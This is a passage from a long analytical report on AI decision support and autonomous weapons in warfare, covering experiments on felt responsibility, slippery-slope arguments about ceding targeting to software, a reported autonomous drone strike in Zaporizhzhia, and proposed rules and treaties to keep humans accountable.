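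The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, studied the same plane on a less advanced radar and concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more sophisticated system, had a better picture. The Vincennes crew misread accurate data, which supports the general point that people can make fatal errors even with good data. But the case is a poor example of people rejecting a machine's advice, because Aegis never advised that the plane was civilian.

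### Feeling less responsible

Salatino and colleagues measured how responsible 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels felt for their decisions while playing drone pilots. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack groups of enemies, sometimes with an AI recommendation. In some cases an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong. In others it would endanger civilians, while holding back would endanger allied troops. After seeing the outcome, participants rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

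Participants rated their feeling of responsibility at 75.2 on average without AI and 69.1 with it. The average was also slightly lower under the shorter deadline, at 70.8 compared with 73.3. These differences are statistically significant but small, and participants still felt largely responsible when they had AI. They attacked in about 60 per cent of the morally difficult cases, and the study reports no significant effect of AI or time pressure on how often they attacked. It does not report how often they followed wrong advice.

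The same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) also had cadets play drone operators, with two AI advisers that behaved differently. The cadets reported feeling less responsible with either adviser. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, rose in morally difficult cases. Researchers often measure this feeling by asking people to judge the time between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter when people feel they caused the result. So people may say that the machine shares responsibility while still experiencing the act as their own.

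Having a choice also affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 online volunteers supervise a delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. Software left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. People left with one action felt less responsible than the others, but having two, four or six made no significant difference. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

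This resembles a targeting screen that offers one recommendation and a button to refuse it, but an officer can usually delay a strike, whereas the volunteers had seven seconds to save a falling drone. If the same pattern holds for officers, offering a second real option, such as sending a drone to look again, might do more to preserve their sense of responsibility than adding several ways to attack. The study also found a drawback to offering more options: people made better choices when the software left them only one action. However, that software was never wrong in the first nine emergencies, and an army could not assume its own software would be as reliable.

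### The moral buffer

Long before these experiments, Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that software for decisions that can harm people might create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets users separate themselves ethically from their actions. The screen may show a target as a symbol and a strike as a menu option, so the user is thinking about efficiency while ordering a death. Cummings thought the danger would be worse if people saw the interface as a legitimate authority, because they could then feel they were only complying.

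Cummings presented the moral buffer as a possibility and did not measure it. The buffer could affect the conduct of a war only if it made users feel less responsible and that feeling made them more willing to cause harm. The Belgian experiments support the first step, but they do not show that the display caused the effect, because participants used a screen both with and without advice. The attack rates in those experiments do not support the second step.

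The "moral car wash" in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* differs from numbing by the interface, because the user may know what a strike does and want the software's approval as cover. A more vivid picture of the target might help a numbed user, but it would do little for someone looking for an excuse.

Military habits of obedience could add to the problem. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) compared civilians with officer cadets who received orders from an authority figure. The cadets had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed, even when disobeying helped someone. If they saw a machine's recommendation as an order, refusing it might feel less like their own decision than it would to a civilian. The study involved human orders, so this is only a reason to be careful when applying results from civilians to soldiers.

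### From cheating to killing

Some of the best evidence that delegation changes conduct comes from experiments about money and honesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. They sought more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* reports that the research comprised 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, and that naming a goal was enough to make them less restrained.

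*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found something similar when people divided money with a stranger. Those who chose to involve an AI gave away significantly less. People who normally cared more about others were the most likely to use the AI, which makes it less likely that its users were simply less generous to begin with. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility also used it more often.

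The cheating experiments cannot show how many more civilians would die if armed forces delegated more decisions to machines, because killing in war differs from cheating. A cheat knows the act is wrong and gains from it personally, whereas an officer who orders a strike usually believes it is lawful, earns no money from it and must follow rules that others can enforce. Most people are also more reluctant to kill than to lie for a small reward. Even in Holbrook's simulation, participants were less willing to change a verdict of "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

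The use of vague instructions might carry over to military decisions. A commander might hesitate to write "accept that one name in ten is wrong" but readily ask for a longer list of targets, which the software would produce by using a lower threshold for evidence. The result would be the same, but the commander would not have to state the harm being accepted. This explanation fits less well where an army writes that harm down, as the officers interviewed about Lavender said theirs did when it set limits on civilian deaths. Researchers could test the idea by having some officers set an explicit error rate for a targeting program and others choose only a goal, then comparing how many doubtful targets each group accepted.

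### How others assign blame

People may delegate partly because they expect others to judge them leniently. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier et al., 2021) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The study examined how people judge such decisions, so it does not show that the decision-makers felt less guilty.

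When a machine is involved, onlookers can judge people by a different standard rather than simply blame them less. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments, with 1,811 participants, about car accidents in which harm was unavoidable. Participants judged ordinary drivers by whether they had minimised the harm, but judged people monitoring self-driving cars by whether they had intervened, and tended to favour those who had. If the public judged officers in the same way, an officer who let a bad recommendation through might be criticised more harshly than one who wrongly overruled the software. That could give officers a reason to intervene even when the software is right.

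The wording of a report can also affect blame. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor that compared "Dr. AI advised" with "The AI system was used to advise". People assigned responsibility differently depending on the phrase, especially if they had little experience of such systems. A government that announces that "the AI identified the site" may therefore affect how the public assigns blame before anyone knows who approved the strike.

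Officials may assign blame differently. After the Vincennes disaster, nobody in the chain of command blamed the machine, which Crowe said had "performed as designed". Crowe held Iran principally responsible, and the inquiry recommended no disciplinary action against the crew. US Department of Defense records show that the defence secretary also told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. The navy later gave the captain a medal for his tour of duty. The crew's superiors considered time pressure and the fear of attack enough to excuse them.

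### Officers and volunteers

Of the three effects, only the drop in felt responsibility has direct support from experiments that compared military personnel with and without AI. There were two such studies, both by the same team, and the drop was small in the one whose figures are given above. One of the two tested only 36 people, many of them probably cadets. The studies support the modest claim that officers in training report feeling somewhat less responsible when a machine advises them, but they do not show that experienced commanders stop caring about whom they kill.

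The evidence that people often follow wrong advice comes mainly from civilian volunteers, and the West Point cadets did much better on a simple task. In the imaginary list of 1,000 targets, 20 are wrong. A reviewer who would recognise all 20 when working alone would let about two through if wrong advice swayed them as often as it swayed the cadets, and 12 or 13 at the rates Holbrook measured.

Real reviewers might do worse than either figure suggests, because people in both experiments gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. With decision support, as Wood warned, the recommendation often comes first. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures, and training the staff to resist automation bias would not correct it.

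The evidence that people blame others less when a machine is involved is weakest for the military, because it comes from general experiments and stories about cars. None of the studies tested how serving officers judge a colleague who followed a machine's advice, even though officers sit on the boards that decide whether a colleague's career continues.

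## Whether small steps lead to abandoning responsibility

The cadets and officers in the Brussels experiment felt only slightly less responsible when an AI advised them. A drop that small would matter little on its own, but critics of military AI expect it to grow. They argue that an armed force accepts software that sorts images, then software that proposes targets, and each step makes the next one easier until nobody treats the killing as their own act. Johnson calls this a slippery slope. People who make this kind of argument oppose a step, whether or not it is acceptable in itself, because they think it makes an unacceptable later step likely.

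Logic textbooks usually list slippery slope arguments among the fallacies. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, the philosopher Wibren van der Burg (2012) calls them seldom fully convincing but not fallacious. *Living on a Slippery Slope* grants that some are cogent but advises against using them in political debate, because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change. Armed forces often have good reasons to change, so a critic of AI-assisted military decisions has to show how small steps would lead people to abandon responsibility.

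### Vagueness, precedent and causes

Some slippery slopes depend on vague words. In the ancient paradox of the heap, someone removes grains of sand one at a time. Removing a single grain never turns a heap into something that isn't one, yet eventually only one grain remains. The same reasoning applies to the time an officer needs to check a target. If an hour is enough, an hour minus one second is surely enough too, and after 3,590 such steps the officer has ten seconds. That is absurd, but nobody can name the step at which the time became too short. An army can respond by setting an arbitrary minimum, just as governments set speed limits. Ten minutes may be no better than nine and a half, but everyone can tell when an officer has broken the rule.

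Other slippery slopes depend on precedent. If a ship's guns may fire automatically at a missile, consistency may seem to require the same for a drone, and then for the aircraft that launched the drone. Anyone who wants to stop before the aircraft has to name a relevant difference, such as the pilot inside it. In a 1993 book review, *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, van der Burg treats precedent and vagueness as two aspects of the same problem, because a precedent is hard to limit when the terms that justify it also cover the next case.

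A causal slippery slope can occur without vague words or a precedent, because one decision changes the circumstances in which people make the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A clear distinction between A and B offers little protection, because the risk depends on whether other people will stop at A. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* stresses that one step can lead to another by making it more likely, without making it inevitable or even highly likely.

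People who favour a first step often say that if we can stop now, we will be able to stop later. Volokh replies that different people will be making the later decision. A general who introduces a targeting program remembers how staffs worked without it, but the officers who decide twenty years later whether to give the program more authority may not.

### What makes a slope argument sound

Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, treats a warning against trying heroin as a reasonable slippery slope argument. The user can stop at first, but at some point no longer can, and from there the drug leads to ruin. Nobody can tell in advance where that point lies, so the safe course is never to start. Walton also asks what drives a person down the slope, which with heroin is pleasure in the early steps and fear of withdrawal in the later ones.

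A slippery slope argument is incomplete if it gives only the first step and the terrible outcome. When British MPs voted in 2015 to allow the creation of children with genetic material from three people, critics called it the first step to designer babies. Walton thinks their argument fails as stated, because they offered no evidence of how Parliament would lose control. Johnson's remark that the "logical end" of the slope is an AI commander by itself has a similar weakness, although the biases he describes elsewhere could be some of the missing causes.

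Van der Burg adds two conditions: the same person or institution must take all the steps, and the steps must be alike in relevant ways. An insult that starts a fight, which then starts a vendetta, is not a slippery slope, because people are reacting to one another. Johnson's Taiwan crisis is not one either, because two governments take turns to respond. An army that gives its own software a little more authority every few years does meet both conditions.

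Even when a slippery slope argument is sound, the benefits of the first step may outweigh the risk. Suppose a new system would certainly save 100 lives but would also raise the chance of a later disaster that kills 1,000 people. The system is worth having if it raises that chance by 5 percentage points, for an expected loss of 50 lives, but not if it raises it by 15 points, for an expected loss of 150.

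### Six stages

The feared slope in military AI has roughly six stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts data | Find the targets and choose among them |
| 2 | Proposes targets or plans | Choose among the proposals |
| 3 | Proposes targets or plans | Approve by default |
| 4 | Acts unless somebody objects | Veto |
| 5 | Acts alone within limits | Set the place, the time and the kind of target beforehand |
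| 6 | Sets the aims | Carry them out or look on |

Lower cost is the most likely cause of the move from sorting to proposing. Volokh illustrates the effect of lower cost with street cameras. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want simple ones, and 60 per cent want cameras with face recognition and permanent recordings but would settle for simple ones. Suppose also that 30 per cent of those who want cameras of either kind will vote against them because of the price. A proposal for the full system then gets 42 per cent of the vote and fails, while a proposal for simple cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the simple cameras are up, adding the rest costs almost nothing, and 60 per cent vote for it. The people who wanted only simple cameras have helped to bring about the full system, which they most opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

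Software that marks vehicles in drone footage needs drones, data links and trained staff. Once an army has paid for those, adding a program that ranks the vehicles as targets costs little. Officers who would never have bought a complete target-recommending system may accept one as an upgrade. Maven grew from tagging objects to recommending weapons, which fits this pattern but does not prove that cost was the reason.

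Officers can go from choosing targets to approving them by default as deviations from the rules gradually become normal. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had seen damage to rubber seals on earlier flights. Those flights landed safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. An officer who skips a check and sees no harm can likewise conclude, wrongly, that skipping it is safe. If 2 per cent of the targets a program recommends are wrong, someone who approves ten without looking has an 82 per cent chance of making no mistake, and about an even chance of approving 34 without one. Every success makes checking seem less necessary. If nobody investigates the strikes afterwards, the officer will not learn from the failures.

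Outsiders can rarely tell whether a staff has reached this stage. In *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, Project Ploughshares warns of "rubber-stamping" by the people who approve targets, and complains that there is little information about how often they reject the software's recommendations.

People who stop checking recommendations also get worse at checking them. Philosophers call the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice "moral deskilling". Officers learn what to ask about a target by arguing over questions such as whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of the people beside it. An officer who has instead spent years approving recommendations may not notice that there is anything to ask. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that machines risk eroding human judgement as they take over roles people used to hold.

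This loss of skill can become an argument for the next step. The careful reviewer imagined earlier prevented 16 of 20 wrong strikes and mistakenly refused 20 good targets. Suppose a successor with less practice prevents only four wrong strikes and refuses just as many good targets. Commanders could then reasonably say that waiting for approval is hardly worth the delay, and let strikes go ahead unless somebody objects.

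Moving from required approval to a veto matters most when staff run out of time. If reviewers reach only 400 of 1,000 targets before a deadline, the other 600 strikes cannot go ahead under a rule that requires approval, but all go ahead unreviewed under a rule that only allows a veto. Moral deskilling is plausible but poorly documented among soldiers. The experiments on machine advice followed people for a single task or session, which is too short to detect a loss of judgement that would happen over a career.

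Rivalry is the main pressure on armed forces to move from weapons that a human can veto to weapons that act alone. A person needs time and a working link to the weapon to veto an attack. An enemy can break that link by jamming radio signals, or use faster weapons that leave no time for a veto. The Global Challenges Foundation also fears that competition will lead armed forces to use systems before testing them enough. An army that would prefer to keep the veto may give it up because it expects its rival to do so.

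**From limits to aims.** No armed force has publicly let software set its aims, such as whether to seek a ceasefire or march on the enemy's capital. Getting there would take a change in attitudes. Volokh thinks that when the law allows something, people often infer that it is probably right, especially if the subject is complicated, they trust the institution and they have no strong views of their own. Many people are in that position with military AI.

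People's attitudes to an option also depend on the alternatives. In an experiment Volokh describes, half of the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one thought the mid-priced one was the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people favoured the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, letting software choose the aims of a campaign might seem moderate once somebody has proposed letting it decide when to go to war.

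People can also misjudge the earlier steps. Volokh warns that people will give more weight to benefits that are quick to see and easy to count than to drawbacks that are not. The Pentagon could count the targets it had struck in Iran, but nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, it had still not published its inquiry.

Any of these pressures can act at more than one stage, and public attention will probably fade as the steps continue. Volokh observes that reporters like novelty and are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series.

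### Multiplying the chances

Even someone who thinks each transition is likely should doubt that all five will happen. If each has a 79 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five happening is 0.79⁵, or 31 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent.

This calculation can mislead if all the transitions share a cause. Suppose strong military rivalry is as likely as not. If it is strong, each transition has a 98 per cent chance, and if it is weak, 60 per cent. The first transition is still 79 per cent likely, the average of the two. But the chance of all five is

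½ × 0.98⁵ + ½ × 0.60⁵ = ½ × 0.904 + ½ × 0.078 ≈ 0.49.

The chance of reaching the last stage rises from 31 to 49 per cent, although the first step is no more likely than before. Averaging the chances before multiplying them hides the cases in which all the steps go the same way.

| Transition | Chance that it follows the previous one | Chance of getting this far | Chance that rivalry is strong if it has |
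|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% | 62% |
| 2 | 84% | 66% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 58% | 81% |
| 4 | 91% | 53% | 88% |
| 5 | 93% | 49% | 92% |

In this model of an imaginary army, no step changes the chance of the next. But each step gives an observer more evidence that rivalry is strong, so the observer would see each step as more likely than the last and might wrongly conclude that earlier steps help cause later ones.

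Van der Burg criticised Walton for neglecting the possibility that a first step may be a symptom of some broader process rather than a cause of what follows. His example is the growing acceptance that patients must consent to treatment, which may be one sign of a wider respect for autonomy that could later change other medical rules.

The right response depends on what drives the slope. In the example, an agreement that turned strong rivalry into weak rivalry would cut the chance of all five transitions from 90 to 8 per cent. An army that only refused the first step would face the same pressure to take it the following year. If low costs and lost skills drive the slope instead, refusing an early step or retraining the staff could do more good. All the figures here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Multiplying the chances also assumes that armies go through the stages in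 order.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian experts and officials believe the drone that killed them was fully autonomous, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

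The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which sent out radio signals. Investigators who examined this type of drone found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code showing what kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

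They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and select a target there, such as a propane tank, by itself. The Insider reports that the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the station. A navigation failure therefore seems to have caused the three deaths, whichever target the drone had selected.

This account comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones of this type, each containing an Nvidia module, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people. Still, the missing antennas and readable code are physical evidence, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July.

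If the account is right, Russia has reached the fifth stage with at least some weapons. Previously, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only at the end of an attack, to lock on to a target an operator had chosen. Ukraine says Russia has been testing the autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. In Crimea, Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets, and no deaths have been reported.

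The drones also show that an army can skip stages. These operators went from choosing each target to setting limits beforehand, without first approving a program's choices by default or being limited to vetoing them. Rivalry is a likely reason, since a drone that needs no radio link can keep working when the enemy jams radio signals. Cheap computers must have made the step easier. But jamming could explain both the older lock-on software and the new drones, in which case the software did not lead to the drones. If armies that use lock-on software without facing much jamming also moved on to full autonomy, that would be evidence that the software itself was a cause.

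Somebody chose to attack a petrol station in a city and sent an experimental drone there without an antenna, so nobody could call it back. Those people can be held responsible for the deaths. Blaming the drone's software would abandon that responsibility rather than show that nobody could be held responsible.

### Warnings about human judgement

In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned that AI is crowding out human judgement. At a three-day UN meeting earlier that year, many governments and campaigners said that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

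These warnings show that the concern extends well beyond academic critics, but they are weak evidence of a slope because they don't measure any decline in judgement. People can have less time for judgement without any lasting loss of it, just as a surgeon who has to hurry one operation may take proper care over the next. To show a slope, researchers would need to follow the same staffs for years and find that they judged less well, or less often, even when they had time.

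### Lines that have held

Some armed forces have automated some decisions about using force and left others to people. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to automate nuclear retaliation, but its Perimeter system still left the launch to an officer in a bunker. The US Navy has had guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves since about 1980, and its captains still decide whether to attack another ship. However, automatic fire has not remained confined to defence. The Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since the 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them on its own.

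An army can also reverse a small step more easily than a legislature can. Volokh was writing mainly about voters, lawmakers and judges, who need a new majority to undo a decision. A general can order staff to go back to checking every target, and US Central Command did tighten its targeting procedures after the Minab strike. But staff who have lost the necessary skills cannot regain them immediately, and a general who thinks the enemy is faster may never give the order.

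A firm limit on later steps can make the early steps safer. Volokh suggests that a constitutional right to own guns might lead some gun owners to accept registration, because they would no longer fear that it would end in confiscation. Similarly, officers who trusted a ban on letting software order a nuclear strike might be more willing to use software that checks warnings. Existing laws and policies may or may not be firm enough to justify that trust.

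Observers can also disagree about whether the same series of steps is a slippery slope. According to Van der Burg, many American doctors and lawyers saw Dutch euthanasia policy as a series of small surrenders, while most of their Dutch colleagues saw a long public debate that settled the easier cases before turning to the harder ones. He thinks trust explains much of the difference, because the Dutch had more faith in their doctors.

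Defenders of Maven could describe its growth in the same way. Their case would be strongest if officials had debated each expansion on its merits and sometimes refused one. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for such debate.

### Drone crews

Remote warfare is a partial test, because many people expected it to make killing feel like a video game. In a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Johnson argues that it did not, citing the emotional bonds drone pilots form with their targets and the lasting mental health problems many pilots suffer. He concludes that objecting to AI weapons because they take human emotion out of war is too simple.

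Johnson names no study of the drone crews, so it is hard to know how common these reactions are. If they are common, they are evidence against the idea that each technical step away from the battlefield makes people care less. But a crew may watch one man for days, see him with his children and then see what the missile does. An officer approving names from a list sees none of this. The crews are close to the first stage, where people find and follow the target themselves, so we may learn little from their experience about someone who spends 20 seconds on a recommendation.

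Feeling distress is also different from taking responsibility. A pilot can have nightmares about a strike they never questioned, and an officer who has checked every fact and is ready to explain the decision may be calm.

### Spreading responsibility

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, published a stronger version of the claim. In this version, the old fog of war left the chain of responsibility intact, but AI splits agency among developers, data engineers, procurement officials, operators and commanders "until responsibility disappears". The human in the loop is then like a signature on a document, legally traceable but irrelevant to what the document says.

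Militaries divided the work of killing long before AI. In a bombing raid in the Second World War, some people chose the city, others planned the route or loaded the bombs, and the man who released them might never learn whom they hit. Any of them could have felt that someone else was responsible for the raid. AI adds more people to the process, and some of their work is harder for a commander to inspect, but these are differences of degree.

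A longer chain also contains more people who bear some responsibility. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) say in *Integrators at War* that integrators, the people who fit a developer's system into a military organisation, are responsible for linking the developers with the users. Like the testers in Colonel Baker's case, an integrator who keeps quiet about a known fault is to blame even if the officers who use the program are not.

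Whether a long chain makes mistakes less likely depends on how the people in it behave. Suppose five people could each catch a wrong target. If each independently has a 50 per cent chance of catching it, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. If the same five people, using the same software, each assume that the others have checked, and so each have only a 5 per cent chance of catching it, all five will miss it 77 per cent of the time.

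More automation does not by itself remove anyone's responsibility, and the six stages are a poor measure of how much responsibility people have abandoned. Wood's soldier, who studies the ground before launching an autonomous weapon, is at the fifth stage but takes more responsibility than an officer at the third stage who approves whatever appears on the screen. The most dangerous transition for responsibility may be the early one from choosing to approving by default, which requires no new weapon or public decision. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* therefore opposes a general ban on military AI and instead calls for armed forces to reassert the responsibilities that commanders cannot give away.

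### Signs of movement

Armed forces could find out which way they are moving by tracking a few things over several years.

| What to track | Movement down the slope | Movement back up |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors that testers slip into target lists | Reviewers catch fewer each year | Reviewers catch more |
| Targets that nobody has reviewed by the deadline | The strikes go ahead | The strikes wait |
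| Exercises with the software switched off | Staff can no longer do the work | Staff practise and improve |
| Limits on where and what autonomous weapons attack | They widen without a fresh decision | Somebody must justify each change, and some requests fail |
| Wrongful strikes | Officials blame the system | A named official explains what happened |

A fall in the number of errors human reviewers catch would be more worrying than a rise in the number of autonomous weapons. An army could buy thousands of these weapons and still set their limits very carefully. It could also involve a human in every decision while its reviewers gradually stopped checking for errors.

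These records would show whether armies move from one step to the next, but not whether the first step causes the second. To test this, an army could compare similar units that face the same enemy, some of which let staff approve targets by default while the others require a full check. If, after three years, 12 of 20 units in the default group had asked to replace approval with a veto, compared with 3 of 20 in the other group, that would be good evidence that the early step makes the later one more likely. If the two groups asked equally often, pressure from the enemy would probably explain the requests.

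## Rules and institutions meant to keep people in charge and answerable

If an army found that its reviewers were catching fewer errors each year, it would need a way to reverse the trend. Governments, humanitarian organisations and software companies have proposed many rules to keep people in charge of the use of force. They are easiest to compare by what they protect.

| What the rule protects | Example | Who has to act | How it becomes a formality |
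|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A minimum review time for each target | Commanders, who must accept fewer strikes or find more reviewers | Staff leave the file open until the time is up |
| Understanding | A screen that shows how old the data is | Developers, testers and trainers | Users click past the warning |
| The power to refuse | A refusal that stops the strike until a superior answers it | Commanders | Superiors override every refusal, or punish it |
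| Accountability afterwards | A record of who approved what, and a published inquiry | Governments | The inquiry stays secret, or blames a junior officer |

Staff need both the ability to recognize a problem and the power to stop an attack, and one protection cannot replace the other. If CNN's sources are right that the military ignored warnings before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff understood the problem but could not stop the attack. The officers who described Lavender could reject a name, but 20 seconds was too little time to find a reason to.

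### Nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said something similar. North Korea and Israel are the only nuclear-armed states not on their list.

These are political statements that no court can enforce and no inspector checks. They rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but not much else. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have complied with them, since it left the launch to a person.

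The wording also covers only the decision, although AI may shape the assessments and options that leaders see beforehand. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to an alarm. Software has classified the alarm as genuine, estimated how many missiles the country will lose by waiting, and ranked three options, all of them strikes. The president still decides, but mostly based on assessments that nobody has had time to check.

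The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That would cover the analysis of warnings as well as the launch. But an officer who passes on a machine's warning without checking it still counts as a human in the loop. A later administration can also drop the policy.

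In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends a much stricter rule: armed forces should never build AI decision-support systems into nuclear command and control. This ban would be easier to understand than a promise of human control, but it would also exclude a program that gave officers good reason to doubt a false alarm. A compromise would let software cast doubt on an alarm but never raise or confirm one. The software might dismiss a real attack, though that danger matters less to a country whose submarines could still retaliate.

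### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for other weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get an operator's instructions before continuing. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets may require a new review.

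The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Arms Control Association criticises this omission, and the think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase has not changed since 2012 and has been central to the American position in UN talks. There is a case for flexibility, because a ship's crew under missile attack needs a different level of judgement from a staff choosing which house to bomb. But without a definition, an outsider can hardly show that any particular level was too low. The requirement also concerns design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing its operator to exercise judgement, even if the operator never does. A separate clause requires users to act with "appropriate care", but the word "appropriate" raises the same difficulty there.

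Some defensive weapons need no senior review, including supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from incoming missiles. That exemption is reasonable because the case for automation is strongest there. Two other limits on the directive are more serious. It does not apply to the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* points out, although the agency has used armed drones abroad. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that ranks targets for an officer to approve can fall outside the rule, however strongly it influences the officer.

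It is hard to judge how much the directive restrained the Pentagon by late 2026. The department's website has the 2023 text. But because the directive is not a statute, the board that Hegseth set up in January 2026 can waive it.

Congress could make such rules harder to waive. According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that "support or materially influence" planning, target development and recommendations to attack, which would close much of the policy's gap on decision support. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Mark Kelly added a provision in the Senate to keep humans in authority over lethal force. These provisions bind nobody unless they become law, and they could become formalities if "authority" means only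 that somebody must click a button.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control.

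According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN arms conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a binding commitment to American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions have some basis, since governments agreed to work on a text but can still refuse to be bound by it.

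António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. In August he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). Three days after the conference, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

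The ICRC would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, in a limited area and for a limited time, where no civilians are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

According to the Ukrainian account, the use of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia broke several of these proposed rules. Its operator sent it to a petrol station, which is not military by nature, in a city full of civilians, and nobody could call it back. Wood's imaginary soldier, who sends a weapon to hunt tanks in one square of the map, might comply with the rules if there were no civilians in the area and the weapon could disable itself. The rules distinguish these cases better than a general demand for human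 control would.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as many did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind its members and might discourage others from buying them, but it could leave out the armed forces that use them most. Those forces are proceeding without a treaty. For example, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon was pressing ahead with its new command.

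Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not address most of the problems with decision support. Its bans would not have applied to the Minab strike if a person ordered it, or to the 20-second approvals that officers described in Gaza.

### The British debate

British policy also leaves "appropriate" undefined. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

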